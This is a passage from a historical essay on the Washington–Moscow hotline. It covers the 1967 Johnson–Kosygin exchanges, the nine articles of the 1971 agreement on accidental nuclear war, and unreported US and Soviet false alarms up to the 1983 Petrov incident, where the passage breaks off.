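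The next morning Kosygin wrote that a "very crucial moment" had come. If the fighting did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take an "independent decision", which might bring the two powers into "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". He proposed that Johnson demand that Israel stop fighting, and said that Moscow would warn Israel of "necessary actions", "including military". Moscow sent the threat at 8:48, and Johnson had it in English seventeen minutes later, at 9:05. Khrushchev's letter in 1962 had taken eleven and a half hours.

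Johnson's advisers met in the Situation Room. In *244. Memorandum for the Record*, Saunders wrote down what Richard Helms, the CIA director, remembered of the meeting. Helms said that for the first couple of hours, people spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard in a meeting of that kind. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military." He also wondered aloud whether the Soviets might think the United States wanted to bring down the Syrian government. Others worried that a polite answer would look like backing down. Johnson sent one anyway, 34 minutes after he received the threat.

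| Sent, 10 June | From | Main point | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Israel must stop within hours or Moscow will act | The State Department calls in the Israeli ambassador |
| 9:39 a.m. | Johnson | Israel reports that the firing has stopped | Kosygin disputes this within five minutes |
| 9:44 a.m. | Kosygin | Israel is advancing on Damascus | The Americans look for independent reports from Syria |
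| 10:58 a.m. | Johnson | Israel accepts UN arrangements; has Moscow pressed Syria? | Kosygin has his officials contact Damascus |
| 11:31 a.m. | Kosygin | Fighting continues near Kuneitra; the leaders should stay in touch | He does not repeat the threat |
| 11:58 a.m. | Johnson | The fighting appears to be ending | The exchange ends |

Johnson and Kosygin spent much of the morning trying to find out what was happening in Syria. Johnson had assurances from Israel and an embassy in Tel Aviv, but he had no way of reaching the Syrian government. Kosygin had "constant and uninterrupted communications" with Damascus. Each leader asked the other to vouch for the side he could not reach. Officials in the Situation Room learned the best news of the morning, that Israel had accepted the UN's cease-fire arrangements, from television coverage of the Security Council, and an adviser added it to Johnson's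 next message.

Johnson's message also gave the United States a stake in whether Israel kept its word, which affected how the Americans talked to Israel. At 10 a.m. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach told the Israeli ambassador that Washington had passed on Israel's assurance to the Russians. It had better be correct, he said, or "our credibility with the Russians would suffer". But Rusk had sent Israel a sharp warning the night before, and the Israeli foreign minister had said in the early hours that he hoped for an actual cease-fire soon. By then, Miller notes, Israel had also finished capturing the Golan Heights, the high ground on the Syrian border. Kosygin's threat may have shortened the fighting by a few hours, but the documents don't show whether it did. Some senior American officials wondered afterwards whether they should have let Israel go on to Damascus.

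Johnson sent his own warning by moving the Sixth Fleet. While he was out of the room, McNamara suggested turning it towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines watching the fleet would report the change at once. Johnson came back and told McNamara to go ahead. He did not mention the move in any of his messages that day and left the Soviets to infer its meaning, though two days earlier he had used the hotline to explain a military movement so that they would not misread it.

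McNamara's later account of the morning is more dramatic than the documents. In a passage that Miller quotes, he summed up Kosygin's message as "if you want war, you will get war" and said that Johnson had ordered the fleet close to the Syrian coast. Kosygin had actually threatened to use force against Israel, warned about where that might lead, and ended by asking for Johnson's views. The written order to the fleet called for "moderate speed" and kept the ships west of a line more than a hundred miles from Syria. The morning was still dangerous, as Thompson and Helms both remembered, and a Soviet captain who saw the fleet turn would not have known about its orders to stay back.

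Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. That fairly describes Kosygin's first message, but he could have sent the same words through an ambassador, and he would then probably have waited much longer than 51 minutes for a calm reply.

### The later crises

There is much less evidence of how leaders used the hotline after 1967. In the India–Pakistan war of December 1971, the Soviet Union supported India and President Richard Nixon leaned towards Pakistan. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". Miller, who quotes the passage, remarks that the hotline's creators had not had this use in mind, though Kissinger evidently did not find it odd.

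American official accounts say that the two governments used the hotline again during the war of October 1973, which Egypt and Syria began by attacking Israel. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* also includes the war in its list of uses. But the gravest Soviet message, a letter from Brezhnev, came by telephone rather than over the hotline. Dobrynin read it to Kissinger on the night of 24 October, after Israeli troops had encircled an Egyptian army despite a cease-fire. Brezhnev proposed that the two powers send forces to Egypt together and warned that if the United States refused, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone.

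Nixon's senior advisers met late that night without him and put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. The reply in Nixon's name also went through Dobrynin. The next day the Soviet Union accepted a United Nations force with no troops from either superpower, and the Americans soon began to relax the alert. The official accounts can still be right, because the leaders may well have sent other messages over the hotline during the war, but the alert is not good evidence that the hotline resolved a crisis.

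The same list has entries for the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974, the threat of Soviet intervention in Poland in 1981 and Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982, but it gives no message text, date or sender for any of them. The entries may be correct, but they don't show what either leader wanted from the hotline.

There is slightly more evidence of how the hotline was used after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Miller reports that President Jimmy Carter said he had used it to send Brezhnev the toughest message of his presidency. Soviet troops stayed for nine years. In 1986 President Reagan reportedly used the link to threaten the Soviets for arresting Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist they accused of spying. That year the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sent Reagan a thirteen-page handwritten letter over the new fax machines. Gorbachev and President George H.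 W. Bush also communicated over the hotline during the Gulf War of 1991.

Miller observes that most of these cases were wars that other countries had started, in which Washington and Moscow feared clashing with each other. None of the known messages reported an accident with a nuclear weapon, although the risk of accidents had been one of the main arguments for building the link.

### What leaders wanted from a message

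Johnson and Kosygin used the line in 1967 in nearly every way that leaders later did. Johnson reassured Kosygin about U.S. aircraft, bargained over the terms of a cease-fire and asked what Kosygin had said to the Syrians, while Kosygin made a threat. These uses overlapped. Kosygin's threat was also an opening bid, and his request for Johnson's views let Johnson answer it without making a threat of his own.

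Reassurance worked best when the other side could check it, as Kosygin could with the position of the American carriers. Johnson had more trouble reassuring him about the Israeli cease-fire. He passed on in good faith what Israel had told him, but Kosygin had a different report from Damascus, and for about an hour Johnson looked either badly informed or dishonest. A government that vouches for an ally over the hotline risks its reputation on information it may not be able to verify.

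Threats were easy to send but hard to interpret, which is why Thompson went back to the Russian text to look for one word. A written threat from the head of government also leaves less room for retreat than a diplomat's hint. Kosygin was able to retreat partly because he never specified what military action he meant, and could let the matter drop once the fighting slackened.

Leaders also sent messages outside crises, which the Soviets did not always accept. Johnson once had the operators inform the Soviets about the Apollo space missions, apparently without complaint. But when Carter sent Brezhnev a more personal note, the Soviets regarded it as an improper use of the link. Carter had broken no clear rule, since the 1963 memorandum left "emergency" undefined. The Soviet objection is still understandable, because if the emergency line also carries friendly letters, the recipient can no longer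 assume that a message is urgent.

### Why an ambassador was often the better choice

The Liberty incident suggests one reason why leaders kept using ordinary diplomats. The State Department official who telephoned the Soviet embassy at 10:15 a.m. could pass on the news without waiting for anyone to draft and approve a letter from the president. The Soviet diplomat repeated the message as he understood it, which immediately confirmed that he had grasped it. The official called again when the facts changed. Johnson did not approve the hotline message until 11:00, and transmission began at 11:17.

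An ambassador can also explore an idea before his government commits to it. He can explain the reasons for a hard phrase, watch the reaction and report back. By October 1973, Kissinger and Dobrynin had dealt with each other privately for years, and each understood well how the other's government worked. But the recipient may not know whether an intermediary speaks for his leader, as Kennedy had found in 1962. There was no such doubt when Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, read out a letter from Brezhnev.

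Miller also raises several objections to the hotline itself. Speed can do harm when the danger is that leaders will act too hastily, and a vague message sometimes lets the other side back down without losing face. A direct exchange between leaders can also overtake other negotiations and leave out the officials and intelligence analysts who know most about the subject. In 1967 Johnson reduced the risk of leaving out experts by gathering his advisers before he replied. But the exchange was then no longer the private conversation between two leaders that popular accounts imagine, and drafting by committee used up some of the time the line had saved.

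Officials may disagree about whether to use a hotline at all. During a dispute over the sea border between the two Koreas in December 1973, American policymakers argued about whether the line between Seoul and Pyongyang should be "activated". Washington and Moscow also had to decide whether to use their hotline whenever something went wrong.

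## What did the 1971 agreement require, and what did it leave out?

Under the 1963 memorandum, a government that lost a bomb or saw something unexplained on its radars did not have to tell the other side. The agreement of 30 September 1971, which has nine short articles, made some messages compulsory for the first time. Its requirements are loose, however, because in the most dangerous cases the government that would have to report an incident also decides whether it is serious enough to report.

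### How the agreement came out of SALT

From November 1969, the SALT delegations mainly negotiated how many long-range missiles each side could keep and how far each could build defences against them, but they also discussed accidents. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), these discussions showed enough shared worry about accidental war to make an agreement look likely, and the delegations handed the subject to a special working group.

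The Soviet delegation began by asking for much more than it got. On 30 April 1970, during the second round of talks in Vienna, its head, Vladimir Semenov, proposed that the two countries take "organizational and technical measures", some of them jointly, against accidental and unauthorized launches. He also wanted them to agree on what to do if such a launch happened anyway, and on how to reduce the danger of war from a "provocative attack" by a third party. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, summarized the proposals that day in a telegram, which an editorial note to Smith (1970), *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*, quotes.

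His only concrete example was a limit on where submarines carrying ballistic missiles could patrol. A missile fired from just off the coast leaves much less time to check a warning than one fired from another continent, so the idea was somewhat relevant to false alarms. But it would also have restricted forces, and the final text included nothing like it.

The timing was poor because American troops entered Cambodia that week. Smith wrote to Nixon on 6 May that the Soviets had harshly criticized the American proposals that day and that the Kremlin must have been tempted to suspend the talks. He still answered Semenov on accidents the following week, on 12 May, as planned.

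According to a document from the National Security Archive (1973), a research institute that publishes declassified files, officials in Washington first had him revise his draft answer to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems" for dealing with accidental or unauthorized launches. A joint system would presumably have required each side to show the other how it controlled its weapons. Article 1 of the agreement kept Semenov's phrase "organizational and technical" almost intact but left out the word "jointly."

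In July Kissinger discussed the problem of accidental war with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that the technical means of notification would cause no undue difficulty, but that some of the cooperation Moscow was proposing would be a significant political change. In line with his view, the agreement consists largely of notification and contains hardly any other cooperation.

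Kissinger also told Dobrynin that Nixon would not limit missile defences without limiting offensive missiles too. Dobrynin asked why they could not settle for a partial accord, but Kissinger refused. He objected to separating the two limits, though, and an agreement on accidents included neither, so it could go ahead alone. FAS reports that by the summer of 1971 the delegations had resolved the main issues and sent drafts to their governments. Secretary of State William Rogers and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed the agreement in Washington that September.

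The 1971 agreement required the two countries to be careful with their nuclear weapons and to report some mishaps, but it did not limit how many either could build. The first limits on weapons came almost eight months later. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the two countries signed a treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on the number of their strategic ballistic missiles on 26 May 1972.

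### The nine articles in order

In Article 1, each government promises to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its existing safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Organizational safeguards include rules that prevent any single officer from launching a weapon. Technical ones include permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without a code from higher authority. A government that removed its locks would plainly break the promise, but one that considered them good enough could keep it without improving them. The article covers only weapons under each government's own control, so the United States made no promise about British or French weapons.

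The main duty to report accidents is in Article 2, which requires the parties to notify each other "immediately" of an accidental, unauthorized or other unexplained incident "involving a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon", if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applies even if no weapon has detonated or the cause is unknown. A bomb missing in a burning aircraft or a launch that no one had ordered could qualify.

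The government whose weapon is involved must also make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". It could send a disposal team to a bomb lying in a field, but the task was nearly impossible for a missile in flight, because missiles couldn't be recalled and American missiles in service carried no device for destroying them by radio. The requirement to make "every effort" allows for failure. In that case, the most useful thing a government could do would probably be to tell the other side where the missile was heading.

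Under Article 3 the parties must notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detect "unidentified objects", or if there are signs of interference with those systems or the communications that serve them. As in Article 2, the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, but Article 3 adds that the war must be "between the two countries". If Soviet radars picked up what Moscow took for a Chinese missile, the risk might be of a war between the Soviet Union and China, so Moscow could argue that it had no duty to tell Washington.

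This article requires the state that detects a possible threat to notify the other. If Soviet radars detect unknown objects coming over the Arctic, the Soviet Union must tell the United States, which is also the country most likely to have fired them. This is useful if the alarm is false, because the United States can immediately say that it has launched nothing. If the attack is real, the attacker learns only that the other side has noticed, half an hour or less before it would have found out anyway. Reporting interference is harder, because a government that says its radars have stopped working reveals a weakness when an enemy could best exploit it.

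Article 4 requires each side to give advance notice of any planned missile launch that will extend "beyond its national territory in the direction of the other Party". The duty applies whether or not there is a risk of war, and an outsider with a map could usually work out whether a launch was covered. The article does not specify how far in advance the notice must come, or whether it must include the time, place or type of missile. Still, these were the easiest notices to make routine, and a 1987 protocol reproduced by the United Nations later assigned them to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in the two capitals.

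Article 5 covers "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents", including those that do not meet the conditions for compulsory notice. Each side promises to act in ways the other is less likely to misinterpret. That could mean postponing a bomber exercise for a few days after an unexplained explosion. Each side may also volunteer information or request it when "in its view" this would help to avert a nuclear war. The right to ask is useful because a question seems less like an accusation when it follows an agreed procedure. But the other government has no duty to answer.

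Article 6 requires the parties to make "primary use" of the hotline for urgent messages. They may send less urgent messages through any channel, including their embassies. The word "primary" allows them to telephone an ambassador as well, which had been an hour faster than the hotline in the USS Liberty incident of 1967. An accident report sent by hotline went to the other head of government, whereas a call between two duty officers might have been quicker and caused less alarm.

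Article 7 provides for consultations about how the agreement is working and about possible amendments, but only "as mutually agreed", so either side can decline. In December 1972 the two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for questions about the SALT agreements, and made it responsible for the 1971 agreement as well. The commission made consultation regular, which Article 7 alone would not have done.

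Article 8 makes the agreement's duration unlimited, and no article provides for withdrawal. Article 9 brought the agreement into force on signature, so neither government had to wait for a legislature to approve it.

### Who decides that an incident is dangerous?

Both of the urgent duties to notify apply only to events that "could create a risk" of nuclear war. Taken literally, the phrase requires only a possible risk, which an anxious official could find in almost any accident involving a nuclear weapon, though a reluctant one could just as easily decide that a crashed aircraft would not lead to war. The agreement gives no examples and names no outside body to choose between these readings. In practice the decision falls to the government that has the accident or detects the unidentified objects, because it is usually the only one that knows about them.

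Secrecy further weakens the duty to report. An accident creates a risk of war mainly if the other side notices something and misunderstands it, so a government that hides a crash completely can argue, with some justification, that the crash creates no risk and need not be reported. States that are better at concealment therefore have fewer incidents to disclose. The incidents most likely to call for a notice are those the other side has at least partly seen, so the notice serves more to explain the event than to reveal it.

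This limited duty makes some sense as a way of preventing war. An unexplained explosion is dangerous because the other government may misread it, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the explosion. A duty to report every accident involving a nuclear weapon would also have required each side to keep telling the other about its faulty locks, worn-out aircraft and careless crews. It is hard to imagine either military agreeing to that in 1971.

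The condition also gives officials good reason to hesitate before sending a notice, especially if they half expect the problem to go away by itself. Under Article 2, they send one only when they believe the event could lead to nuclear war, so a message meant to calm the other government also signals danger. If governments reported every accident of a certain kind, the reports would be routine and less alarming. Advance notice of missile tests avoids this difficulty because nobody has to judge the danger first.

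The word "immediately" is also imprecise. The first reports of an accident are often wrong, and an official who wants to be accurate will wait for better ones. The agreement does not require a preliminary notice followed by corrections, or protect a government that gives notice in good faith and turns out to be mistaken. It does not specify what a notice should contain, so a single sentence saying that there had been an accident would satisfy it.

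### Two invented incidents

Suppose an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs crashes in Nebraska farmland in 1975. The conventional explosive in one bomb goes off and scatters plutonium, but causes no nuclear explosion. For the first hour, nobody can get close enough to the other bomb to see whether it is safe.

The crash meets two of the conditions in Article 2, because it is an accident and a detonation is possible. But there is no crisis that week, the aircraft was on a routine flight, and nobody in Moscow has seen anything, so Washington can reasonably decide that there is no risk of nuclear war and say nothing. It then has no duty to the Soviet Union to make the remaining bomb safe, because that duty applies only to incidents that meet the same conditions. It would still send a disposal team to protect the people in Nebraska.

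Now suppose the same crash happens while both countries have forces on alert over a war in the Middle East. The burning aircraft comes down beside a missile base, and American officials think Soviet satellites may have seen the flash. The crash could plausibly create a risk of war, so the United States must notify the Soviet Union immediately, mainly over the hotline. Someone has to persuade the president, or a person he has designated, to release the message. The United States needs to tell Moscow little more than that an American aircraft has crashed, that there has been no nuclear explosion, and that no American missiles have left their silos. If Moscow sees the flash before the message arrives, it may ask under Article 5 what happened.

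In the other case, a Soviet radar station in the far north detects eight objects approaching over the Arctic, and its operators cannot identify them. If they are missiles, they may land within half an hour. This could create a risk of war, so Moscow must tell Washington at once over the hotline. A forty-word question in Russian takes under a minute to send.

The rest takes longer, because the Soviet operators first have to convince their commanders that the objects are real, and the commanders have to reach someone who can approve a message to the president. In Washington, a translator has to read it, and someone has to confirm that no American unit has fired anything. Then the reply has to go back the same way. Two well-drilled governments might do all this in fifteen minutes. While waiting, a Soviet leader would have to decide whether to trust an answer from the only country likely to be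 attacking him.

Oddly, the agreement also requires the Soviet Union to send a message when the United States is the one that knows whether it has launched anything. Article 2 would require Washington to report an accidental launch, but no article would require it to answer Moscow's message if there had been no launch. Washington would have good reason to answer anyway, and the negotiators may have thought this too obvious to write down.

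Small changes in the facts alter the result considerably:

| Change in the facts | Who must notify whom? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The bomber crashes in an allied country | The United States must tell the Soviet Union, if it sees a risk of nuclear war | The agreement creates no duty towards the ally |
| Soviet technicians trace the objects to a computer fault within two minutes | Probably nobody | The risk has passed before anyone can send a notice |
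| The radar picture goes dead and the operators suspect jamming | The Soviet Union must tell the United States, if it sees a risk of war | Signs of interference count as well as unknown objects |
| The objects are American missiles on a planned test towards the Soviet Union | The United States must tell the Soviet Union in advance | Planned launches in that direction need notice whatever the risk |

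The computer fault is the most troubling of these. A false alarm is dangerous mostly while it remains unexplained, when the people who know about it are busy trying to explain it. Once they succeed, they can say there is nothing left to report. Exchanging information afterwards could still help both sides learn how such errors happen, but the agreement does not clearly require it.

### Checks, penalties and missile tests

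Neither government could verify that the other was complying. Satellites could count missile silos, which helped make the 1972 limits possible, but they could not show whether a coded lock worked or whether a radar operator had seen something strange. The agreement included no inspections, exchange of accident records or procedure for investigating a suspected failure to report. A government that discovered such a failure could raise it in consultations if the other side agreed to hold them.

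The agreement also contains no penalties. This is common in arms control, where a state usually responds to a breach by dropping its own restraint. But if the Soviet Union had concealed an accident, the United States would not have made itself safer by concealing one too, let alone by neglecting its own safeguards. The agreement relied instead on each side's interest in preventing misunderstandings, which was strongest when an incident seemed likely to cause one.

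Article 4 covers only a small share of missile tests, because it applies only when a missile will leave the country and head towards the other party. The Soviet Union tested many intercontinental missiles by firing them from Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic, or northern Russia to Kamchatka on its Pacific coast. These flights crossed thousands of miles without leaving Soviet territory. American missiles fired from California to the Marshall Islands did leave the country, but they flew south-west across the Pacific, away from the Soviet Union. The article also didn't cover test launches from Florida over the South Atlantic.

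The narrow wording follows from the agreement's purpose, since the launches most likely to be mistaken for an attack are those that appear to be coming closer. But a radar or satellite may detect a launch well before anyone can tell where the missile is going, and "in the direction of" is a loose phrase for something that follows a curved path around the earth. It is also unclear what it would mean for a launch to "extend beyond" national territory when a submarine fires from mid-ocean, already outside that territory. A later agreement, reproduced in Russian Life (2009), reaffirmed the 1971 duties and dealt with missile launches more broadly.

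The 1971 agreement also did not address how a government would respond to a warning of attack. Launch on warning means firing one's own missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. It protects the missiles from destruction in their silos, but it allows a false alarm to start a war. The question came up in Vienna. According to the National Security Archive document, the American position was that it was "highly desirable" to avoid a situation in which either side felt compelled to rely on the practice. Semenov replied on 15 May 1970 that his own statement was unrelated to accidental, unauthorized or provocative launches.

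The two problems should be considered together because Article 3 can give leaders a few minutes to talk about an unidentified object, but under launch on warning they may have to decide whether to launch within those same minutes. Neither government promised to wait for an answer. He had reason to keep the subjects apart, since a promise not to launch on warning would have limited how the Soviet Union could use its forces.

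### The "provocative attack" by a third power

The most ambitious Soviet proposal concerned nuclear attacks by countries outside the talks. A third power might attack Moscow or Washington to set the two against each other, or for reasons of its own, and the victim might then retaliate against the wrong country. An exchange of information alone would have been hard to object to, but the proposal went further.

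At a concert in the summer of 1970, however, Semenov handed Smith a note that seemed to go considerably further. Kissinger told Dobrynin that it seemed "almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that committed provocative acts. According to the State Department record, Dobrynin said that the Soviet delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording, that he had worried people would read too much into it, and that Moscow would drop the clause if the Americans disliked it.

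Dobrynin was not entirely consistent, because he also said that the major political fact for the Soviet Union was an agreement on provocative attack, and that the individual clauses mattered less. Perhaps Moscow cared little about the exact promise and wanted a public sign that the two superpowers stood together. An informal note at a concert was a convenient way to try out the idea, since an ambassador could disown the wording a few days later without withdrawing an official proposal.

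Washington had good reason to think of China. Only five countries had openly tested nuclear weapons by 1970, and two of the three outside the talks, Britain and France, were American allies. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their common border in 1969. The State Department's *Index* to its SALT documents also supports this reading, since it lists three papers on provocative attacks under its heading for China. All three are among the memoranda of Nixon's National Security Council staff.

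In June Kissinger had reported to Nixon that Moscow's idea of a limited agreement was to restrict missile defences to protection against third-country attacks. Nixon underlined the passage and wrote "very significant! China" beside it, according to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. His remark was about missile defence, so it does not prove how he read Semenov's note, but it shows that he took Soviet talk of third countries to mean China.

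Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon had read the note with the greatest care and considered it too politically important for SALT, and that the two governments should discuss such fundamental questions at a higher level. Dobrynin avoided the suggestion. The Soviets were evidently trying to use the accident talks to reach a political understanding that might isolate China, while Kissinger was trying to use them to get the high-level talks he had been proposing since April.

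The idea then seems to have faded. The State Department index has several entries for accidental attacks after January 1971 but none for provocative attacks. In July 1971 Nixon announced that he would visit China. Signing an agreement that September to act with Moscow against third powers would have been a very strange way to prepare for the trip. The preamble instead states that the agreement is "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country", which would have reassured both Beijing and the American allies in Europe.

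Article 2 preserved a little of the original concern. It required the two governments to notify each other of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation if they saw a risk of war, whoever owned the weapon. If a bomb of unknown origin exploded in a port, for example, each could use the hotline to say that the bomb was not its own. The agreement did not require them to identify the culprit together or to punish anyone.

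Nuclear terrorism raised much the same problem, though it involved no enemy state. In June 1985 the two governments reached a common understanding in the Standing Consultative Commission that applied the 1971 agreement to nuclear incidents involving terrorists or other unauthorized groups. It appears to have usefully clarified the existing duties more than it added to them. If terrorists built their own bomb, neither government would be "the Party whose nuclear weapon is involved", so neither would have a duty to make it harmless. The duty to notify would still apply if one of the governments knew about the bomb and judged that it could lead to war.

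## Were accidents and false alarms reported to the other side?

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly did not report accidents and false alarms to each other. Among the best-documented cases after 1971, the only clear and prompt report came in October 1986, when the Soviet Union told Washington that one of its own missile submarines was on fire in the Atlantic. No notice of any of the false alarms has come to light, although some of them prompted questions from Moscow.

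Unpublished notices may exist, since the two governments sometimes kept whole agreements about the hotline quiet. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a September 1976 protocol that updated the 1971 hotline arrangements and may have stayed entirely secret for years. The Soviet side is even harder to check. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) calls the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent" and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

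| Event | Closest article of the 1971 agreement | What the other government heard |
|---|---|---|
| US false alarm, 9 November 1979 | Article 3, on warning systems | Nothing known from Washington until Moscow complained |
| US false alarms, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Article 3 | Nothing known from Washington until Soviet diplomats asked |
| Soviet false alarm, 26 September 1983 | Article 3 | No notice found |
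| Fire on the Soviet submarine K-219, October 1986 | Article 2, on weapon accidents | Gorbachev told Reagan within about a day |
| Norwegian research rocket, 25 January 1995 | None that bound Norway | Norway gave notice five weeks ahead, but it apparently missed the radar crews |
| Indian missile lands in Pakistan, 9 March 2022 | None; India and Pakistan had their own agreement | India admitted the launch two days later |

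### The alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning headquarters, displayed a false warning of a Soviet missile attack. Staff had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

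The same false attack appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command and in the National Military Command Center, which also housed the hotline terminal. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a briefing for NATO allies, every command identified the data as false in less than six minutes.

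Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, and then another about 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third caller told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but the alarm of 3 June 1980 fits at least as well because it came early in the morning.

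The system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in Britain and Canada, according to a memorandum to Carter published by the National Security Archive, so neither country needed separate notice. Moscow had no such link and probably learned of the alarm from the American press, which had the story by 11 November. Soviet intelligence may have picked up something sooner.

Whether Washington broke the 1971 agreement depends on the meaning of "unidentified objects" in Article 3. No American radar or satellite had detected anything that day. The missiles existed only in a test program, so the United States could argue that there were no objects to report and that any risk of war had passed within six minutes. A possible reply is that the system as a whole did report missiles and that aircraft took off in response. The narrow reading is probably legally stronger, but it means that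 the article may not have covered the best-known American false alarm of the period.

Leonid Brezhnev complained four days later. Vance (1979), the secretary of state, told Carter on 13 November that Ambassador Dobrynin had delivered an oral message from Brezhnev that day. Some accounts give 14 November, but Vance was writing on the day. Brezhnev spoke of "extreme anxiety" and a "tremendous danger", and said that such errors must be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or the defence secretary. He cited only "reports", which is good evidence that he had received no official notice. He did not mention the 1971 agreement, although Article 5 explicitly entitled him to ask for information.

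There is no sign that Moscow told Washington about two false alarms in the Soviet warning system in 1978 and 1979. Podvig describes the first, on 13 January 1978, when a senior Communist Party official visited a radar station in the Soviet Far East. The unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode to demonstrate it, without warning his superiors. The computer displayed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military command. The army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979 the system made a similar mistake with the trajectory of an American missile that its operators used for calibration. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, may not have known about either incident.

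### Three weeks to write a reply

American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. Odom, in *Memorandum From the Military Assistant to the President's Assistant*, called it "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp answer. The Soviet news agency TASS had published similar commentary, which gave his view some support. NATO was also due to decide in December whether to put new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and officials expected Moscow to use the false alarm to turn allied opinion against the missiles.

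Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, took the complaint more seriously. In a note of 16 November, released by the State Department (1979), he wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He also asked whether Washington would not be concerned if it learned that a Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes.

According to the National Security Archive, Vance mistakenly approved the harsher version of the US reply to Brezhnev, which Shulman and others found insulting, and then did not want to reopen the matter. A State Department official delivered it to a diplomat at the Soviet embassy on 4 December. In it, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control". The Soviets replied later that month that they had raised the matter out of "profound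 and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

By then several allies had received a fuller account. The Pentagon gave the gist to the Dutch military attaché on 14 November because the Dutch parliament was about to ask, and on 28 November the State Department sent its diplomats a briefing for the rest of NATO. The briefing contained at least one error, about why the fighters had taken off, but it explained that test data had escaped from NORAD and how quickly officers had spotted it. A similar explanation would have answered much of Brezhnev's question. Odom may have been right that the Soviets wanted propaganda, but an insulting reply was a poor way to deny it to them. The exchange also gave both governments a reason to keep quiet next time, because admitting a fault seemed to invite a propaganda campaign and asking about one had drawn a rebuke.

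### The alarms of 1980

The next alarm, on 14 March 1980, came from a real launch. The Soviet Union fired missiles from the area of the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. According to a White House memorandum published by the National Security Archive, American computers projected that one of them might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command raised its readiness, and the president's command aircraft began to roll. Officers ended their emergency conference call after five minutes, once they saw that both missiles would land in Kamchatka.

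Article 4 probably did not require the Soviets to announce this test, because the missiles were not going to fly beyond Soviet territory towards the United States. For a few minutes, the Americans could not know that. Advance notice would have taken little effort and might have prevented the alarm.

American computers then produced three false warnings in ten days, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip and badly designed messages. NORAD constantly sent other command centres reports giving the number of missiles it had detected, normally zero. The fault replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so on 3 June the reports showed 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines.

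Bomber crews started their engines that morning, and the president's command aircraft taxied into position but stayed on the ground. Commanders went no further because the radars and satellites themselves showed nothing unusual. Another airborne command post took off in the Pacific after NORAD had judged the warning false, and stayed up for several hours. NORAD kept its computers running to find the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. Some bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

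The Soviets had to ask about these alarms as well, and did so through ordinary diplomatic channels. Foreign Minister Gromyko raised them with the American ambassador in Moscow, and on 16 June, about two weeks after the first June alarm, Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them in Washington. This time the Soviets got a civil answer. Muskie said that a false signal would not create a "danger of war", because people would check it before anyone acted. Neither conversation seems to have covered the alarm of 28 May, which the public did not learn about for decades.

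Muskie's answer was reassuring but incomplete. The following month Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. He added that NORAD had not been able to make the suspect chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that statement. To be frank with Moscow, the Americans would have had to say that they thought they had found the cause but could not prove it.

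### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer near Moscow reported that a Soviet satellite had detected a missile launched from the United States. Within a few minutes it reported several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment, which seemed to be working, and the satellite pictures, which showed no missiles. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would not consist of a handful of missiles, and that the satellite system was too new to trust. A military commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

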